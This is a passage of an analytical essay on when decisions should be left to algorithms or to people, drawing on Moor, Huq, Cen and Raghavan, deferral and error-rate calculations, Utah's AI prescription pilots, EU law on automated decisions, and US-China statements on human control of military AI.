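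- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* Suppose self-driving cars greatly reduced deaths, but accidents soared whenever people took over. There would then be a strong moral case for not letting them take over.

The last rule is harder to dismiss than the driving example suggests, because removing the steering wheel would also remove one way for a person to intervene if the next software update had a fault.

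Moor proposed instead asking in each case whether a computer or a person would better serve people's goals. The only thing he thought people should always decide themselves was what their basic goals and values should be, and which should take priority.

### Values inside a target or a threshold

Moor thought this limit would hardly restrict computers, because people rarely change their basic values. But ordinary decisions often require someone to choose between those values. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients. One is 30 and would gain 25 years of life from a transplant. The other is 60 and would gain only 10, but will die within weeks without it. Even if both predict perfectly, a program designed to maximise years of life will choose the younger patient, while one designed to prevent deaths this year will choose the older.

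The threshold at which a prediction justifies action also reflects a value judgement, even if a technician chose the figure.

How much Moor's limit restricts computers therefore depends on whether people can state their priorities in advance. If they can, a program can apply those priorities to thousands of cases. If people discover their priorities only when they face a hard case, the limit leaves far more decisions to them than Moor expected.

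Using a computer also makes it easy to hide who made the value judgement. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when managers had decided to lay off the 20% of staff with the least seniority and the computer only listed them. With a language model, managers may not have chosen a criterion at all. If a manager tells it to pick staff "fairly", its training determines how it weighs long service against skill, and the manager may never learn what weights it used.

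Huq draws a limit similar to Moor's. He would keep machines out of decisions that have a moral component or offer nothing suitable to predict. Critics of software that evaluates teachers, for example, say nobody has a good measure of what a teacher contributes. But Huq also thinks machines could make bail decisions, which have a moral component because somebody has to set the threshold. His limit works only if people can separate setting the threshold from making the prediction.

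### Answering for a decision and having the authority to make it

"One cannot sue a computer," Moor wrote. He thought the people who let a computer decide remain responsible for checking that it is competent and that using it serves their values. On this view, somebody must answer for the system, regardless of who is legally liable when it causes harm. But a person need not decide each case, just as a minister can answer for a tax office without reading every tax return.

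A family that has lost its housing benefit may also want to know why. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, as when an appeal court declines to hear a case. He adds that an algorithm does have reasons behind it, which people supplied when they chose its target and data. This shows that the system is not arbitrary, but it does little to help the family. If officials say only that they trained the program on ten years of records, the family still doesn't know which fact about them mattered, or whether it was true.

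Moor distinguishes the *ability* to make a decision from the *power* to make it. Many people may be able to make an American president's decisions well, but only the person who won the election has the power to. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't give a machine the authority to decide. People have to delegate that authority, and they can refuse.

Refusing to let a better machine decide can harm people. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city gave in to pressure from residents, and the people who took over the decisions found defective pipes at a far lower rate. An elected city government was entitled to make this choice, but some households presumably kept dangerous pipes for longer because of it.

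People who apply a law can also show that it is wrong. When some American states made the death penalty automatic for certain crimes, many juries refused to convict murderers. A machine that applied the law exactly would have sentenced those defendants to death. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *Woodson v. North Carolina* that courts must consider the individual offender and offence before imposing a death sentence. But juries have also refused to convict for unjust reasons. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and the men later admitted to killing him.

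Huq accepts that human discretion can help the law develop and can limit the power of those who write it. He doubts that this justifies giving each individual a right to a human decision, because legislatures and other institutions can also revise rules. If machines give governments and large companies too much power, he thinks individuals who separately demand human decisions are unlikely to change that.

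### Being heard

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and considers it the most powerful argument for a right to a human decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on the American legal guarantee of due process.

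Huq objects that people with weak cases will appeal too. Suppose a program refuses 200 applicants for housing, 20 of them wrongly. Of those 20, 15 appeal, and so do 85 of the 180 it rightly refused. A human reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals that are appealed and 20% of the right ones. The reviewer then corrects 12 errors and makes 17 new ones.

Whether the appeals do more good than harm depends on how bad each kind of error is. They do if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.4 times (17 / 12) as bad as a wrongful grant. A wrongful refusal that leaves a family homeless may well be worse than that. But if housing is scarce, each wrongful grant may also deprive another family of a home.

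The people who appeal may not be those with the best cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge grades their children deserved. Huq would rather spend the money on testing and correcting the whole system, which would also help people who never appeal. This reply is less convincing while the system is still faulty, because people like Taylor need somewhere to live before anyone has improved the software.

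Some people value a hearing even if it doesn't change the decision. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who feel officials treated them fairly are more willing to obey the law, though others have challenged the evidence. Huq points out that a human hearing can also be humiliating. A welfare claimant may have to describe personal failures to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or dislikes them, and might prefer a machine.

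When Huq wrote, few programs could take in an argument that their designers had not anticipated. A language model can read Taylor's letter explaining the mistake and change the decision, so she might no longer need a person for that. But she may still need a person if she wants a listener who knows what it would be like to lose a home. Huq suspects that the wish for such a listener is little more than a matter of taste, which later generations may not share. Solove and Matsumi (2023) disagree in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

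Mercy is one such consideration. Huq says that nobody has a right to mercy, so hoping for it can't support a right to a human decision. A defendant could accept this and still prefer a court where mercy is possible.

### The claim to be an exception

When a program is right about 95% of people, nobody knows in advance which 5% it will get wrong. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that good average accuracy is not enough to justify seriously harming a particular person. They say the decision-maker should presume that this person is an exception, and go ahead only after taking enough care to rule that out. The care required depends on the possible harm, how much the program accounts for the person's circumstances, and how much uncertainty remains.

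Cen and Raghavan's most extreme example is a program that predicts whether a newborn baby will ever commit murder, so that the state can lock up future murderers for life. Even if the program used every fact available at birth, too much would depend on things that had not happened yet. They think no amount of information about the baby could justify the sentence.

Cen and Raghavan also distinguish between predictions that a simple threshold would treat alike. Suppose a program gives two defendants a 30% risk, one based on thousands of similar past cases and the other on ten. The second estimate could easily be far too high, so under their proposal a court would need to find out more before jailing that defendant.

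The right doesn't let people cancel any decision they dislike. A system can respect it and still make mistakes, or violate it even when the decision is correct. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would wrong even those who happened to get the correct sentence. The right is therefore useful in bail cases, where a jailed defendant can't show that the decision was a mistake because he can't prove that he would have come back to court.

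Cen and Raghavan apply the idea to Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose formula is secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court rejected his appeal, partly because he could have checked the information about him used in the score. But it also ruled that such a score must not be the deciding factor. Cen and Raghavan object that the court relied on the tool's general accuracy without asking whether it suited Loomis's case.

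Another concern is that one program can repeatedly make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose qualified applicants each apply to the same five employers. If human recruiters each wrongly reject 20% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five employers will reject about 3 in every 10,000. If the employers all use one program that wrongly rejects only 10%, all five will reject 1,000 in every 10,000. The program makes half as many mistakes but leaves over 300 times as many qualified people rejected everywhere they applied. The employers could avoid this by using different programs, so this is more an argument for variety than for human recruiters.

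A presumption in favour of the defendant can also endanger others, because someone released on uncertain evidence may go on to harm somebody. Cen and Raghavan partly allow for this by letting decision-makers defend a system by arguing that changing it would disproportionately harm other people. Their proposal does not require a person to make the final decision, as long as somebody has ensured that the system takes enough care.

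### Choosing for oneself

People also make choices about their own lives that may have no correct answer for a machine to find. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists naming a child, finding a partner and planning a holiday among the decisions people may not want to leave to an algorithm, and attributes some of this reluctance to a desire for control.

Sunstein's *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) weighs the effort of deciding and the harm from mistakes against the value of learning and of developing one's own preferences. Someone who doesn't care about pension funds may reasonably let an expert or a program pick one, but a reader who never chooses their own books may never find out what they like.

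Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* gives more weight to learning, citing the philosopher John Stuart Mill's comparison of people's mental and moral powers to muscles that grow only with use. On this view, a person who always accepts a program's recommendation may get better cars and holidays but become worse at judging what matters. The argument is strongest for choices people face repeatedly, and weaker for a single emergency operation, where the patient has little to gain from practice.

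Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma in which people without AI may be overwhelmed by complicated decisions, while people who use it may let whoever designs the options steer them. A program that explains the differences between three pension funds leaves more of the choice to its user than one that presents a single fund and a button marked "accept".

Accuracy can also become meaningless when a choice changes the person making it. A couple deciding whether to have a child can't simply ask a program to predict which option will suit their preferences, because becoming parents may change those preferences.

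### What it costs to keep a decision human

Suppose 30 of every 1,000 patients with some illness die when doctors choose the treatment, and 20 when a machine does. A hospital that leaves the choice to doctors for the sake of human dignity would lose ten more patients per 1,000. Sunstein argues that when lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces bias and noise, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong". Leaving decisions to people can also mean jailing more people than necessary, since the New York bail study suggested that a program could have jailed far fewer without any rise in crime.

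When a person decides instead of a more accurate machine, it matters who bears the added risk. A patient who understands the figures and still asks for a human doctor mainly risks their own life. A hospital that gives everyone a human doctor imposes the risk on patients who would have chosen the machine. In a bail case, even if the defendant freely chooses a human judge, the choice affects others, because a judge who wrongly releases a dangerous person endangers the public.

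Huq treats the American federal sentencing guidelines as a simple algorithm and uses them to show that human discretion can do harm. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow them. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Greater variation alone doesn't prove the sentences got worse, since the old rules may have treated different cases too much alike. The racial disparities are more worrying, because the studies compared similar offenders.

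Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The machine decision must come from a system that has sound data, meets professional standards and respects privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Huq limits his argument to governments' decisions about individuals, and to types of decision with plenty of past cases to learn from. He also concedes that many of the systems governments used were highly flawed. His argument challenges people who would reject even a good system, but it doesn't justify accepting a bad one.

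### Which decisions people want to keep

The public is less hostile to algorithms than this debate might suggest. In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch (2023) asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in various situations. People were about equally divided when they were told nothing about either. Many more chose the algorithm when given a very brief description of the data it used. When told only about the human's experience, people shifted moderately towards the human. Sunstein and Reisch called these results highly preliminary.

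The results suggest that many people have no fixed view and respond to whatever they learn. But describing an algorithm's data doesn't prove that it is accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would change their minds if they knew it made fewer mistakes. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025), however, reports evidence that many people distrust algorithms and would prefer a human.

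Sunstein and Gaffe give several reasons why people may not accept an algorithm even if it is accurate. Some have moral objections to letting an algorithm judge a defendant or a patient. Others believe that an expert has knowledge the algorithm lacks, which is sometimes true. People also forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's, so a system that makes half as many errors as a doctor could still lose the public's trust after one bad case.

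*Accuracy Is Not Enough*, an experimental study, found that people may reject an algorithm because they think it doesn't fit the task. It warns against treating all such resistance as ignorance, and argues that people's objections can alert policymakers to problems they would otherwise miss. For example, food assistance applicants whose working hours change every week may see at once that a program using last month's pay will get their income wrong, while an official who has never applied may not know that their hours vary.

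## Rules for dividing decisions between machines and people

An agency that takes applicants' objections seriously still has to decide which cases a program may settle alone. Moor proposed asking each time whether a computer or a person would better serve people's goals. To answer that, the agency needs facts it can check beforehand, such as how often conditions change and how soon people notice mistakes.

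### Six tests

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgement, and Klein for his on firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that the setting must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens next, and that the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, but people who pick shares don't, even though many feel just as sure of themselves.

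Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicions but didn't wash his hands, so he was infecting them. A bank gets similar feedback if its high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted.

A program that learns from past cases also needs a regular setting and good feedback. Gigerenzer's *stable-world principle*, from his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He adds that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. But people aren't always the better choice in an unstable world. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that people struggle to learn weak cues, while a formula can find and apply them every time. Both people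 and machines may decide less well in an unpredictable setting, so the agency has to compare how much each declines.

Stability and feedback help show how often machines and people will each be wrong. Three more tests concern the stakes: whether anyone can undo a mistake, how much harm it does, and whether people agree on the goal. Public agencies often fail the last one because, as Saxena and colleagues note, they define good outcomes poorly and inconsistently. The final test is whether a person has time to decide. Here is a rough assessment of four decisions.

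| Decision | Stable setting? | When mistakes come to light | Reversible? | Harm from a mistake | Agreed goal? | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card payment | Partly, since thieves change their methods | Days or weeks | Usually | Small | Mostly | Seconds |
| Prescribing a cream for mild acne | Yes | Weeks | Usually | Small | Yes | Days |
| Jailing a defendant before trial | Partly, since laws change | Months after a release, never after a detention | No | Large | No | Hours or days |
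| Launching nuclear weapons | Almost no past cases | Too late | No | Catastrophic | No | Minutes |

One answer can outweigh all the others, so it would be a mistake to add them up like points. Nobody could check every card payment by hand, and that is nearly reason enough to let a machine decide. For a nuclear launch, the possible harm is so great that governments would do better to find ways of giving people more time, even though the lack of time seems to favour a machine.

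### A break-even calculation

A simple example shows how much stability matters. Suppose a machine gets 4% of cases wrong in normal conditions and a person gets 6% wrong. Then something changes and nobody notices. The machine now gets 40% wrong, and the person, who partly adapts, gets 10% wrong. If *q* is the share of cases that arrive after such a change, the overall error rates are

machine: 0.04 × (1 − *q*) + 0.40 × *q*

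person: 0.06 × (1 − *q*) + 0.10 × *q*.

If all errors are equally serious, the machine is better only when *q*, the share of cases that follow an unnoticed change, is below 6.25%. With a steady flow of cases, that threshold equals about 23 days of cases a year.

Faster feedback raises this limit. If the agency detects each change after a quarter of the affected cases and then switches to the person, the machine is the better starting choice as long as fewer than about 21% of cases follow a change. So an agency that can't make its machine more accurate may still be able to make it safe enough to use by checking its results sooner.

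The limit falls if errors after a change do more harm than ordinary ones. This is plausible, because a machine may repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone can reverse it. If each such error is *k* times as bad as an ordinary one, the machine is better only when

*q* / (1 − *q*) < 1 / (15 × *k*).

The limit is the original 6.25% when *k* is 1, about 0.7% when *k* is 10, and about 0.07% when *k* is 100.

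A very small risk of a very large loss can also cancel the machine's advantage. Suppose an ordinary error costs $1,000. In normal conditions the machine makes two fewer errors per 100 cases, which saves $20 a case. If it also adds a one-in-500,000 chance of an irreversible $10 million loss, that risk costs $20 a case on average, which offsets the saving. To be 95% confident that the risk was below one in 500,000, the agency would need about 1.5 million cases without such a loss.

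Average outcomes are a poor guide for anyone who could not survive a large loss. A company that runs a 1% risk of bankruptcy every year has about a 40% chance of going bankrupt within 50 years, however profitable its typical year is.

### Deferral

The agency can split its cases between the machine and people through *deferral*, in which the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Alur and colleagues describe this as a popular way to bring human judgement into algorithmic predictions.

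Let *m* be the machine's chance of error in a given case, *h* the person's chance of error in the same case, *C* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a review. The machine should pass the case on when

*m* × *C* > *R* + *h* × *C*,

which is the same as *m* − *h* > *R* / *C*. If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $40 and the person would be wrong 6% of the time, the machine should pass on any case in which its own chance of error is above 10%. If an error costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 6.4%. If it costs only $200, the threshold rises to 26%, because most reviews would cost more than they saved.

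The rule should use the person's error rate for that kind of case, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. If reviewers get 15% of the hard cases wrong, a machine with a 12% chance of error should decide those cases itself, even though 12% is above the original threshold. In 2018 the computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel showed how to train a model to defer when the person is likely to do better, rather than whenever its confidence is low.

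Deferral fails when the machine underestimates its chance of error, because the rule relies on that estimate. After an unnoticed change, the machine in the example might still estimate a 4% chance of error when the real chance is 40%. It would then keep every case, even though each would cost an average of $400 in errors, compared with $140 if a person decided it (a $40 review plus a 10% chance of a $1,000 error).

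The agency can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the cases the machine is sure about. Suppose it checks one case in 20, which adds only $2 to the average cost of a case. If the machine's error rate is still 4%, the chance of finding four or more errors in the first 20 checks, which takes 400 cases, is less than 1%. If the rate has risen to 40%, the chance is about 98%. Four errors in 20 checks would be a good reason to stop the machine. The method works only if the people checking can find out the right answer, which is easier for an income calculation than for a bail decision.

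### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying out both deferral and gradual delegation. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system can issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The patient uses a phone to scan their face from five angles and answers questions about their medical history. The app can prescribe only topical treatments, and only for mild or moderate acne (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Severe or complicated cases go to a doctor.

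ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
- In the third stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app has passed to a doctor.

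The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Before the system leaves each stage, it must agree with doctors 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing.

Acne creams do well on most of the tests. Patients can usually stop using a cream that irritates their skin, and most want the same result. The stages also let the state collect evidence while doctors can still catch mistakes. A system whose true rate of agreement with doctors was only 90% would have about a 6% chance of meeting the target of 95 agreements in its first 100 cases.

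The targets are weaker evidence of safety. If 500 patients were treated without serious harm, that would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious harm is below about 0.6%. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 500 on average would have about a 37% chance of seriously harming none of them. Agreement with doctors doesn't establish that the app is right, especially if the doctors see its prescription before forming their own view. If the app uses its own severity score to decide which cases to refer, it will not refer a severe case that it has scored as mild.

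The third stage has to catch any later changes. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors would review 100, which is enough to notice a large rise in ordinary errors but probably not a rare, dangerous error. If Nolla Health replaced its model, the evidence from the first two stages would come from the old model.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. The agreement bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. This gives the company a reason to look for problems even after doctors stop reviewing every case.

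In an earlier and more contentious Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, and complex cases go to a clinician.

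In April the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend this pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment, because a patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects or have started another drug. It also objected that nobody had consulted it first. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal.

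That reply doesn't cover the later phases. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that designs of this kind make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is true and intentional, because continuous review would save doctors no time. Whether less review is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The wrong acne cream will usually cause a rash, but months on the wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug could lead to a stroke.

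### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues for a presumption against predictive optimization, which it defines as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Bail scores such as COMPAS fit this definition, but a program that applies hand-written rules for welfare benefits does not, because it makes no predictions.

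After reviewing 387 articles, reports and other sources, they found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including systems for choosing job applicants, setting loan terms and investigating families for child abuse. They identify seven recurring flaws:

- *A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.* A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if the reason is that she is moving to another city, extra tuition won't keep her at the school.
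- *The data may not measure what matters.* Optum's ImpactPro used predicted healthcare costs to identify patients with the greatest medical needs. Costs understate the needs of people who have trouble getting care.
- *The training data may not match the place where the system is used.* In some areas that used one American bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so the tool led courts to detain too many people.
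- *Social outcomes are hard to predict.* Even for a medical outcome, the sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used did much worse than its maker had claimed. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it rated the right one as riskier 63% of the time, not 76% to 83%.
- *Errors affect groups unequally, and adjusting the algorithm cannot fully fix this.*
- *Proper appeals are expensive.* They take staff time that the system was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, where officials wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, many could not correct the data behind the accusation.
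- *People adapt to the system.* A proposal to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life would have rewarded people whose kidneys failed young, and so weakened their reason to look after them.

The fifth flaw follows from arithmetic. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The tool flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who will not reoffend. In the second group, 200 people will reoffend. The tool flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 800 who will not reoffend. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, although flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Nobody can remove this gap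 without making the tool unequal in some other way, unless its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems, though the evidence was only circumstantial for many of the 56 combinations. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, and they provide 27 questions for developers to answer. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday has little to justify, but the standard should be higher when a government makes the decision, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, or when the system imposes a burden such as jail instead of offering an opportunity.

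They suggest that a university could instead set a minimum standard and choose by lottery among the applicants who meet it, openly admitting that nobody can tell which of them will do best. They accept that a lottery would be unsuitable for bail. An agency could also use simple published categories, such as age and occupation. These are still automatic rules that a computer can apply, so the dispute is partly about who should write the rules and how openly.

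### Replies to the critique

Most of the seven flaws also affect people. For example, a teacher may offer tuition to the student who is moving away. A system can have all seven and still be better than what it replaces.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) quantify this comparison in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, though not as a direct reply to Wang and colleagues. They divide a policy's benefit to the public by its net cost to the government. If a policy helps people and saves the government more than it costs, they call the return infinite.

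One of their examples is a bail algorithm for New York City. An average stay in the Rikers Island jail lasts 115 days and costs about $1,500 a day, but the city saves only about 20% of that for each person not jailed, because most of the staff and buildings remain. Each avoided stay therefore saves 115 × $1,500 × 0.2, or $34,500. They assume that judges who use the algorithm would achieve a quarter of its potential benefit, which would prevent 1,000 stays and save $34.5 million a year. The algorithm would pay for itself if it cost less than that.

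The calculation depends on how judges respond, which nobody had yet measured for the new tool. Ludwig and colleagues also chose algorithms that experts had built carefully, and they acknowledge that badly designed ones can be disastrous. They call for more research and careful trials rather than immediate use everywhere. Their position is closer to Wang and colleagues' than it first appears, because a careful trial is one way for a developer to meet the burden of proof.

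Trials so far have given mixed results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a later paper by all four critics and many others, describes two attempts to help students at risk of dropping out. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advice based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A warning system in Wisconsin schools had little or no effect. Both relied on predictions, so the difference may lie in how staff used them. An agency also has to ask whether better predictions are the best use of its money. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) works out when better predictions do more good than helping more people.

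The opposite objection is that developers can satisfy the critique too easily. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how someone uses power, and can't establish who is entitled to it. Moor similarly distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, but Stone and Mittelstadt also apply the point to suppliers. A private company that sells a risk score to courts gains influence over who goes to jail, and making the score more accurate would not entitle the company to that influence.

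Wang and colleagues agree that meeting their standards is necessary but not sufficient. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that focusing on those standards can still make an unauthorised system look acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about authorisation through democratic decisions but more doubtful about individual consent, because a defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use the score. An agency therefore also needs to find out whether anyone with the authority to hand over the decision has approved doing so, and no accuracy test can replace that step.

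### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

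Because of the word "solely", a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to people with poor scores.

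The ruling does not define how much reliance counts as strong. A lender that follows the score 99% of the time probably meets the test, but the answer is less clear at 70%. The article also does not specify what a human reviewer must do. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, but sets no minimum time per case or standard of accuracy.

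Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

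These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify how well reviewers must perform to meet that requirement. A company could train its reviewers, give them an override button and warn them about automation bias, and the reviewers might still miss most of the machine's mistakes. The law would be easier to enforce if companies had to test their reviewers with planted errors and report the results.

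### American and Chinese statements on military AI

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, the first of its kind between the two countries. It isn't a treaty, and it includes no way for either side to check whether the other complies.

The agreement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still analyse satellite data, estimate whether an attack is under way and recommend a response. The agreement would allow a president to decide in ten minutes with no information except a machine's warning. Petrov, by contrast, could compare the Soviet computers' warning with ground radar. A stronger agreement could require a source of warning that does not depend on the same AI system.

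In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

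Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the nuclear commitment, but "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets in an afternoon is involved in choosing each of them. The two governments would have to settle whether involvement means approving each target or only setting the rules in advance, and how much time and independent information the officer must have. They would also have to decide whether the requirement applies to missile defence, where there may be only seconds to react.
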